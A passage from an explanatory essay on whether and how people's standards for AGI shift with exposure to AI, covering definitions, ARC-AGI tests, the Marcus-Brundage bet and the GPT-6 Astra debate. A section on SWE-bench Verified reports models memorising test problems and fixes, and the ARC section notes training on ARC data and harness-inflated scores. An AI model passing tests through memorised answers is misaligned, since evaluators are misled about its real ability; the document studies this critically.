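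This defence of changed standards also has a weakness, because the observer has to know from something other than the test that the systems that passed were narrow. This was easy with Deep Blue and the IQ program, since neither could do anything else. It is much harder with a language model that writes essays, plays chess and repairs software. If she calls the model narrow simply because it is a machine, she will conclude that narrow systems can pass every test a machine passes, and no machine could ever convince her.

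### Whether the goalposts were in the right place

By the end of 2025, people who followed AI closely disagreed about whether language models had already passed the old standard for AGI. The case that they had is quite strong. In 2010, a machine that could play chess, talk about the game and then change the subject would have seemed general to many people. Hofstadter had imagined something similar in 1979, a chess program that would rather talk about poetry. Nobody required such a machine to do advanced mathematics or a programmer's job, which most people can't do either. On this view, researchers keep redefining each term so that existing machines don't qualify, and the public loses the words it needs to notice what has happened.

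One reply is that people had no agreed standard in 2010 that they could later have changed. Goertzel and Pennachin conceded in their 2007 book that "general intelligence" was not a fully well-defined term. The clearest standard was probably Nilsson's employment test from 2005, which requires a system to do most paid jobs. That is much harder than playing chess or holding a conversation, and the systems of 2025 could not do it.

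Another reply is that the goalposts have moved, but that they were in the wrong place. The people who set them assumed that abilities would occur together in machines as they do in people, so a machine that could pass a law exam could also do a lawyer's work. They cared about the work and chose the exam as a sign that a machine could do it. Tests also tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest tasks for companies to train their systems on. We should therefore expect machines to do better on tests than at work, and people who see this happen are right to ask for more than a test.

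This second reply is reasonable but easy to abuse, because someone who appeals to the spirit of an old standard can read almost anything into it. The appeal is more convincing when there is a record of what people meant at the time. Nilsson wrote about jobs in 2005, so someone who now expects AGI to do human jobs did not invent that requirement to exclude chatbots. If someone says that AGI always meant having a sense of wonder, they should be able to show where people said so.

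The employment test, which requires a machine to do "the jobs people do for pay", gets harder every year even if nobody's idea of AGI changes. This is neither bias nor learning, because the jobs themselves change. In 2022 people paid freelancers to do many small writing and programming tasks. Customers can now give those tasks to a chatbot, so they advertise only the work that chatbots can't do. A fairer test would specify the jobs of a particular year.

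### Signs of learning

If we can't tell from the verdict whether someone has learned or become biased, we can still look at how she revises her standard. Four things suggest that she has learned something:

- She can name the ability that the system lacks. If she has discovered that narrow systems can pass her old test, she should have some idea of what they pass it without.
- She would apply the new standard to people. Nearly everyone agrees that ordinary adults have general intelligence, so a test that most of them fail can't be a requirement for it.
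- She states the new standard before the next system arrives. Otherwise she can draw the line wherever it will leave that system out.
- She says what result would satisfy her, and accepts it if it comes. If nothing could change her mind, she isn't using evidence.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well systems do economically valuable work. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Altman said at the GPT-5 launch in August 2025 that we will have AGI when AI systems can learn continuously. The charter doesn't mention continuous learning, so it is fair to treat his statement as a revision.

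It does well on all four points. Altman named an ability that makes a practical difference. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* how companies train skills such as using a web browser or Excel into their models before release. He points out that this would be pointless if the models could soon learn on the job, as people do. Altman also spoke before the next system came out, and Goertzel had asked for something similar many years earlier. Altman said that AGI would follow once systems had this ability, so a future system could satisfy him. He left open how much learning is enough, but somebody could settle that. In the grocery example, we could check whether the theorem-prover orders less surplus lettuce in its sixth month than in its first.

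The requirement of continuous learning is a little awkward to apply to people. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on IQ tests. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence. Someone who requires continuous learning of machines must either say that he had or explain why a machine needs it and he did not. His case is rare, though, and most people would easily meet the requirement.

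Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a way of choosing tests that does badly on nearly every point. After the IQ program's success, psychologists could have chosen new questions that the average person could answer and the program couldn't. Programmers would then have improved the program, and the psychologists would have needed new questions again. Websites do the same with CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that users must solve to show they are human. Once programs can read the letters, the websites distort them further, until some brilliant people can't read them either.

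This is a sensible way to keep programs off a website, and nobody claims that a CAPTCHA measures intelligence. But a person who chose her standard for AGI this way would be picking abilities because machines lacked them, whether or not they had much to do with intelligence. No result would ever satisfy her, because she would change the standard after each success, and eventually many people would fail it.

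These signs don't prove bias, because an honest observer can feel that something is missing before she can say what it is. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares AI to the graphics in computer games. A player might marvel at how real an adventurer looks by torchlight, then see a game in which hair moves properly, and a year later laugh at the first adventurer's cartoonish hair. The player could hardly have complained about the hair before seeing the better game. So it is reasonable for people to identify some missing abilities only after they have seen a better system. If they do this every time, we have more reason to suspect bias.

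### Gary Marcus's standard

Marcus, who rejected Cowen's claim about o3, writes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, "If a lot of people's goalposts have moved, mine have not." In May 2023 he defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He says Goertzel and Legg both approved this wording at the time.

Around the same time, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew up concrete tests for a bet he offered to Elon Musk. One was to watch a film and say accurately what was going on, including the characters' motives and the plot twists. Others were to do the same with a novel and to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The hardest was to take any proof from the mathematical literature and turn it into a form that a computer could check.

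He published all this, so we don't have to rely on his memory, as we would with most people who say they have always thought the same. The record is fairly short, since the definition dates from after the release of ChatGPT. But he had been proposing since 2014 that AI be challenged to understand complex discourse, which fits the tests with the film and the novel.

He could keep the same definition but apply it differently, because "comparable" reliability isn't a fixed number of mistakes. Someone used to careful machines may stop forgiving them errors that he would forgive in a person, and still believe that he is using the same standard. The film test leaves less room for this, particularly if people take it too and the judges don't know whether a person or a machine wrote each answer.

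Marcus's tests also work reasonably well when we apply them to people. Most adults can follow a film, and many can cook. The test he calls the upper bound is to turn an arbitrary proof into a form that a computer can check. Hardly anyone can do that, so failing this test would not show that a machine lacked general intelligence.

He thinks it is mostly other people who have moved the goalposts, by making AGI easier to claim. He objects to OpenAI's definition because a company could meet it by replacing every worker with a separate narrow system. That would be impressive, but none of those systems would be general. He is right that the definition departs from what researchers had meant by AGI, though it has been in OpenAI's charter since 2018, years before the company sold a chatbot.

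### A judge who is both naive and competent

If exposure to AI can bias people, a judge who has had none would avoid that bias, but requiring no exposure conflicts with requiring that the judge be good at judging.

The visitor from 1995 is unexposed but easy to fool. She has never heard of a program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else, so she will read too much into a good performance. We could give her a year to test the chatbot properly. By the end she would know what it could and couldn't do, but she would no longer be unexposed. If she then changed her mind, we would again have to ask whether she had learned something or had just become used to the chatbot.

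Expertise in human intelligence did not prepare the psychologist Douglas Detterman for what a short program could do. In 2011, after IBM's program Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he challenged it to take an IQ test and said he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge in the near future. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that somebody had already done so eight years earlier. However, Detterman would have called a computer truly intelligent only if it passed a harder version of the challenge, with types of test that its programmers had not seen in advance.

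Judging machines seems to be a skill. Sanghi and Dowe argue that conducting a Turing test takes more intelligence than passing one, and compare the judge to the referee of an academic paper. They think their program could pass an IQ test because the examiner only reads out a list of questions, which takes no such skill. A good judge follows up on the answers, and to do that well she has to know how machines tend to fail. People have mostly learned this by using them, but use is not enough, since Jones and Bergen's judges who often talked to chatbots were not consistently better at spotting one.

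Perhaps she could learn about ELIZA and the IQ program from books, without using a modern system. She would learn not to trust a single test, but reading is also a form of exposure, and it would give her a reference point based only on weak machines. Range-frequency theory predicts that almost anything from the past few years would then astonish her. We could add stronger systems to her reading list, but then whoever wrote the list would strongly influence her verdict.

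Weizenbaum remarked in 1967 that to "recognize" something is to "know again". A judge who has never encountered a machine can recognize in it only what is already familiar from people.

It is easier to divide the work between two groups. People with little experience of AI could decide which abilities matter to them before seeing a system, and experienced testers could then check whether a particular system has those abilities. Courts do something similar when jurors hear from expert witnesses. Nobody would need to be both inexperienced with AI and knowledgeable about how it fails. But the first group would have to tell the testers what to look for, and to do that it would have to state a criterion.

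## Definitions and tests fixed in advance

Step 4 of the argument claims that a moving standard can't be fixed in advance. If so, people who want a fixed standard need an operational definition that will hold no matter what observers have got used to. Researchers have made several serious attempts at one, but some leave the hardest part to whoever applies them, and some of the most precise have gone out of date quickly.

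### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind propose a scale with several levels instead of a single threshold. They grade a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English essays with those of people fluent in English. They also class each system as narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
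|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

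A "Competent AGI" must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think this level best fits what people had usually meant by AGI. But they don't list the tasks, and they decline to say what share of them a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. The scale therefore defines how well a system must do each task but leaves open which tasks count, which is the part people argue about. The prover from the grocery example would be a superhuman narrow system. If its makers went on to teach it bookkeeping, contract law and Portuguese, it would become general at some point, but the scale couldn't be used to work out when.

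According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this all-or-nothing treatment of generality and proposed five degrees of it, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. These degrees would describe the half-educated prover better, though someone would still have to choose the tasks.

Nobody can list everything a general system should be able to do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system has not reached a given level, a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Exposure to AI could affect the standard by changing which tasks testers think to add. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied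 to Google DeepMind, which itself makes AI systems.

The human baseline can also change. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared with AI should be allowed tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, they suggest, the fair comparison may be with a driver with modern safety aids. But if the median accountant uses a chatbot, better chatbots improve the accountant's performance and so raise the standard for AGI, as also happens with the employment test.

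A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a procedure. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition. Testers would measure each faculty with varied tasks, ideally ones that developers had never seen, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score for a faculty is the percentage of these adults it beats. They would usually be easier to beat than the skilled adults specified in the 2023 paper.

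There is still no threshold, because Burnell and colleagues would want "further scrutiny" before drawing conclusions even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They also say that existing tests have large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), so nobody could yet carry out the whole procedure.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

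*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, sets the threshold for AGI at 100 points, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities. It draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
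| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tests are easy for people, such as recalling the gist of a story some time after hearing it. A program like the 960-line one that passed IQ tests would fail these. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

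The paper weights the ten abilities equally but acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage were worth 28 points and the other nine abilities 8 each, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 to about 46. If memory storage were left out, the score would rise to about 63. Changing the weights can't change whether a system counts as AGI, because reaching 100 requires full marks on every ability. The weights matter only to people who use the total to measure how close AGI is. The paper recommends reporting all ten scores, and it warns that a system with 90 points could still have a crippling weakness.

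According to the paper, full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which takes more than a college degree. Many people with general intelligence would therefore fall short of full marks. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories, would have lost most of the points for memory storage.

Although the definition produces numerical scores, it also relies on observers' judgement. It specifies kinds of task, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and other people can decide whether the grading was reasonable. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the questions. But one criterion is whether a system's speech sounds "natural and not robotic", and people who have talked to machines for years may well judge that differently from people who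 have not. No official grader keeps the scores up to date, either. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several newer models.

The paper's treatment of tools is harder to defend. It gives no credit for long-term memory to a system that makes up for forgetting by rereading a huge amount of text or searching a database. It calls such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness, but it has no clear rule for telling a workaround from an ability. Many models use their skill with language to make up for a weakness in logic by writing out their reasoning before they answer, and the testers ran GPT-5 in a mode that allowed this. If that can count as reasoning, it is hard to see why using notes can't count as remembering. A system might use its notes well enough to do, for decades,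 everything people can do, and still not qualify as AGI because it scored zero for memory storage.

Burnell and colleagues made the opposite choice five months later. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what users will deal with. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. Either choice could be written into a definition, but the same machine might be AGI under one and not under the other.

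### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argues that measuring skill is a mistake, because developers can supply as much of it as they like through built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody could have prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Deep Blue played superb chess, but it would get very little credit under this definition because engineers had built in what it needed.

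To put this into practice, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles require only what children know by about age four, such as what an object is. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*, two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

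The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions. The table shows the best results in public competitions, except for the early version 3 result, which is the best score by a commercial model when the test came out. The figures come from the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026); *ARC Prize 2024*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024); and *ARC Prize 2026*, by Faisal (2026).

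| Version | Released | Task | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (2020) | 55.5% (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with more complex rules | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Play unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (2026) | 72.56% (2026) |

The winning program in 2020 searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations until it found some that fitted, which most people would not call learning efficiently. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on version 1. Chollet treated this as a breakthrough but said that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" and that he would develop a new version, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ARC Prize describes version 2 on its website as having the same format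 but resisting brute force.

Later results gave more reason to doubt version 1. Chollet and colleagues describe a program called CompressARC that solved 20% of one set of version 1's puzzles using a network of 76,000 adjustable numbers, compared with many billions in large language models. It had no training before it saw each puzzle. It is impressive engineering and arguably a good example of learning from very little, but like the program that passed IQ tests, it shows that a system can score respectably without being able to do much else.

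The stated purposes of version 3 were to test abilities that static puzzles can't, such as exploring, working out the goal and planning, and to get away from puzzles that AI models had probably been trained on. While checking Google's Gemini 3 on version 2, the foundation noticed that the model's written reasoning used 3 for green and 6 for magenta. These are the codes ARC files use for those colours, but nobody had mentioned ARC or its colour codes to the model. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data, though they could not tell whether this was deliberate.

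In version 3 the test-taker plays a series of small games with no instructions, and the score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level of a game,

level score = (actions a typical person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

with a cap a little above the human level. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for that level, and if it needs 100 it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. To beat the test, an AI has to match human efficiency on average across all the private games.

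The foundation had to change this seemingly exact standard soon after launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the "typical person" was originally the second-best human player on each level, who might just have been lucky. The foundation sensibly switched to a player near the middle of those who finished, but this made the standard easier to meet. If the second-best player took 10 actions, the middle one 15 and an AI 30, the AI's score for that level would rise from 11% to 25% for the same performance.

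ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also says that humans score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The 100% therefore means that every game can be solved by some people, though an ordinary person might fail quite a few of them.

The foundation also had to decide which harnesses to allow. A harness is the software around a model that, for example, passes on its moves and stores its notes. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one. In another, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with special harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who design the harnesses, and it left those scores out of its official ranking. The question came up again in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's harness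 and 99.9% with OpenAI's, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

### A standard that moves by design

In the same month as o3's success on version 1, Chollet wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Chollet and colleagues quote this remark as the idea behind the series, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one revealed. The technical paper for version 3 calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target". The test's makers thus mean to replace it whenever a machine gets good at it, which sounds like the goalpost-moving that people complain about in critics of AI.

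The important difference is that the rule itself has stayed the same since 2024. It requires that no task of a certain kind exist. Each of the foundation's tests is a search for such a task, so a new test doesn't change the rule, just as a new search for black swans doesn't change the claim that a country has none. Unlike the designers of CAPTCHAs, the foundation also has to show that people can solve the tasks it invents.

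The rule would also have improved the argument between Cowen and Marcus about o3. Marcus would have had to name something that ordinary people find easy and o3 could not do. He could have pointed to ARC-AGI-2, which had come out a month earlier. Even Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model that Google released late that year, scored only 31% on it without a special harness. Exposure to AI helps here, because people who know how machines fail are better at finding such tasks.

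Still, the rule doesn't specify how easy a task has to be for people, and the meaning of "easy" may be drifting. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from version 1 and about 300 seconds for one from version 2. In version 3, the designers allow about 20 minutes for a game, although most people who finish need only a few. This resembles the experiments in which students called more dots blue as blue dots became rare. As tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI become rarer, designers may start to accept tasks they would once have considered too hard for people. The foundation chose these limits deliberately and tested them on players, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

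It also doesn't specify when to stop looking. If the best designers find nothing for a month, they may have run out of ideas. People might also go on finding odd little tasks forever, just as psychologists keep finding new optical illusions. Morris and colleagues would ignore failures too specialised to matter in practice, which is sensible, but someone would have to decide which failures those are.

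None of this is a serious problem for research, which aims to find out what machines still can't do. But it is a problem for people who need to know in advance what will count as AGI, because nobody can say in 2026 what version 5 will test. They could agree on a procedure for finding tasks instead of on the tasks themselves. For example, they might give twenty designers six months and a set budget, and call a system AGI if the designers can't find ten tasks that nine out of ten adults can do and the system can't. The numbers would be arbitrary, but everyone would know them beforehand.

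### Leaving the verdict to judges

Other proposals fix the tasks and rely on people to judge the results. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- Four that ordinary adults might manage: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
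- Two that take an expert: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four at the limit of human ability: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

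Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A separate system for each task would not count, but developers may adapt one system to each task within reason, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

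Both men agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. A machine that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two from the hardest group, and hardly anyone alive could do two of those. So the bet is better as a sufficient condition for AGI than as a necessary one. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

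A panel that both men agree on will decide the verdict, with "broad discretion" and months to deliberate if it wants them. Exposure to AI could easily affect its judgement of whether a book is worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. By 2028 the judges will have read machine-written prose for years, and they may have come to value certain good sentences less. The mathematical task is much less vulnerable to this effect because a computer can check the results. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, a clarification proposed testing the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20.

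*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, had drawn 54 forecasters by early 2025, and they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The question resolves according to the terms of the bet, so it also depends on the panel's discretion. Forecasters have to predict both what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 and how the panel will judge it. Related questions on the site each cover a single task, which makes them easier to resolve, but none of them is about AGI. Forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI will be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and 90% for the mathematical proofs.

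The AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that keeps even the tasks secret until the test. A judge designs several days of work that can be done on a computer with internet access, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

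Ng prefers this to Turing's original test, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, because companies build AI to do useful work, not to fool people. He notes that programs in earlier contests did well by imitating human typing errors. He also objects to tests with a published set of questions, because developers tune their models to the questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He would be pleased if every system failed his test, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI lead students to avoid good careers and companies to make bad investments.

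The prover would probably pass Ng's test if the judge set a week of number theory and fail if the judge put it in charge of a shop's orders. A pass on one job would show only that the system could do that job, so Ng would need to say how many judges and jobs are enough. A judge who has often seen AI handle phone calls will probably set a different task, so the test is likely to get harder over time. But the judge can't ask for more than a skilled person can learn and do in a few days, which limits how hard the test can get. Judges could also mark the work without knowing who had done it.

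### Models that have seen the questions

The argument about AGI concerns observers' past exposure to AI, but a model's past exposure to test material also matters. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet. If that text includes test questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, a model may memorize them.

SWE-bench Verified is a good example because OpenAI created it and later gave it up. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and used real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code and has to fix the bug, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Some of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and in 2024 released the 500 that seemed sound. Developers soon quoted their scores on this version whenever they released a model.

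OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. Engineers examined the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required details missing from the bug report, such as the name of a new function, or checked for extra features that nobody had requested. A programmer who had never seen the problems would score about 84% if she failed all 82 and solved the rest, so a score well above that would be a reason to suspect that a model had seen the problems before.

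OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, its own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of a problem's description and fix, including the exact line numbers, from the problem's ID number alone. In a separate case, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and the software version that introduced it.

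OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen before, but it did not estimate the effect on the whole test, so we don't know how much of the 80.9% came from memory. The models had also become better at programming over those years, and we can no longer use the score to separate that improvement from the effect of memory.

Contamination and observers' exposure may also have opposite effects. A model that has already seen the questions scores higher, while the experiments with dots suggest that people who have seen many capable machines become stricter judges. If both happen, test scores and people's impressions will diverge, and those who trust the scores and those who trust their impressions will each have some reason to think the other group is mistaken.

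Keeping test questions secret helps with contamination. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and it praises tests like GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers as a whole. But outsiders can't check whether a secret question is fair, and the engineers had to read the SWE-bench problems to find out how many were flawed. Using reviewers also makes the results depend again on people whose standards may shift.

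A fixed test does not drift as an observer's judgement does, but it can stop measuring what people chose it to measure. In the example of 1,000 systems, a pass was strong evidence of generality when 1% of narrow systems passed and weak evidence when half of them did. Publishing a test and offering prizes for passing it is likely to raise the share of narrow systems that pass from 1% towards 50%. Suppose two people had bet in March 2025 on when AGI would arrive, and had agreed to define its arrival as a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the score the foundation had set for its main prize. Neither could have changed the definition afterwards. In December 2026 four teams passed 85% with programs they had entered in a competition to solve coloured-grid puzzles. The person who had bet on a later date would have to pay, but could still reasonably say that AGI had not arrived.

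## The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra

If people know AGI when they see it, they should mostly agree once they have seen a strong candidate. OpenAI released one, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. It is a language model that can also operate ordinary computer software much as a person does. Within two weeks, well-informed people had said that Astra was AGI, that it wasn't, that AGI had arrived years earlier, and that nobody could tell.

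### The claims

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He thought "we're there", but he invited people to apply the "I'll know it when I see it" standard themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves".

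In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". If he is right, people's thresholds differ, but most are close enough together for a few months of progress to cross them.

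The interview also includes an example of how exposure changes judgement. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by about August 2022, so its staff were used to it when the company launched ChatGPT that November with an older model, GPT-3.5. Brockman recalled that whenever staff have a new model, they see only flaws in the previous one and can't imagine anyone wanting to use it, so he was surprised when the public loved ChatGPT. This is one man's memory, and it concerns whether people would like a product rather than whether it was intelligent, but GPT-3.5 still impressed the public while looking poor to people who had used its successor.

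Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). But he had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay worth that much. In 2024 he had considered a different criterion, whether AI could pass almost any test that people have designed, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"). In September he gave no criterion. If AGI existed in March, it can't have first arrived with Astra unless the meaning of the term had changed.

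Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less enthusiastic about the term. In a podcast interview released two days before Astra, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. He also said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. But Axios (2026) reports that at a preview for customers he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". A year earlier he had said that AGI would need to learn continuously. When the Stratechery interviewer raised that idea, Brockman answered that whether a system stored its memories inside the model or in written notes was a detail.

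### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Supporters of the claim could point to the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what the model can keep between requests. With the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it wrote. With OpenAI's, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit.

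The two well-known figures also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's harness, the setting made hardly any difference. This suggests that Astra could work out the games well enough, and that its main difficulty with the standard harness was remembering what it had worked out. People also keep their memory while playing, so the higher score isn't cheating, although they can do this without special software like OpenAI's harness.

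Astra was also efficient with OpenAI's harness and the maximum setting. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who finished, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but it now says Astra has passed the human level on this measure.

ARC Prize nevertheless said of Astra that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games are small and have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, but Astra did not. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that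 a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard in response to Astra's result.

ARC Prize's next step may be harder to defend. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses those gains to improve further. Both abilities are important, but most people could not pass a demanding test of either. Such a test would not fit Chollet's rule that AGI has arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

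### The AGI Society's comparison

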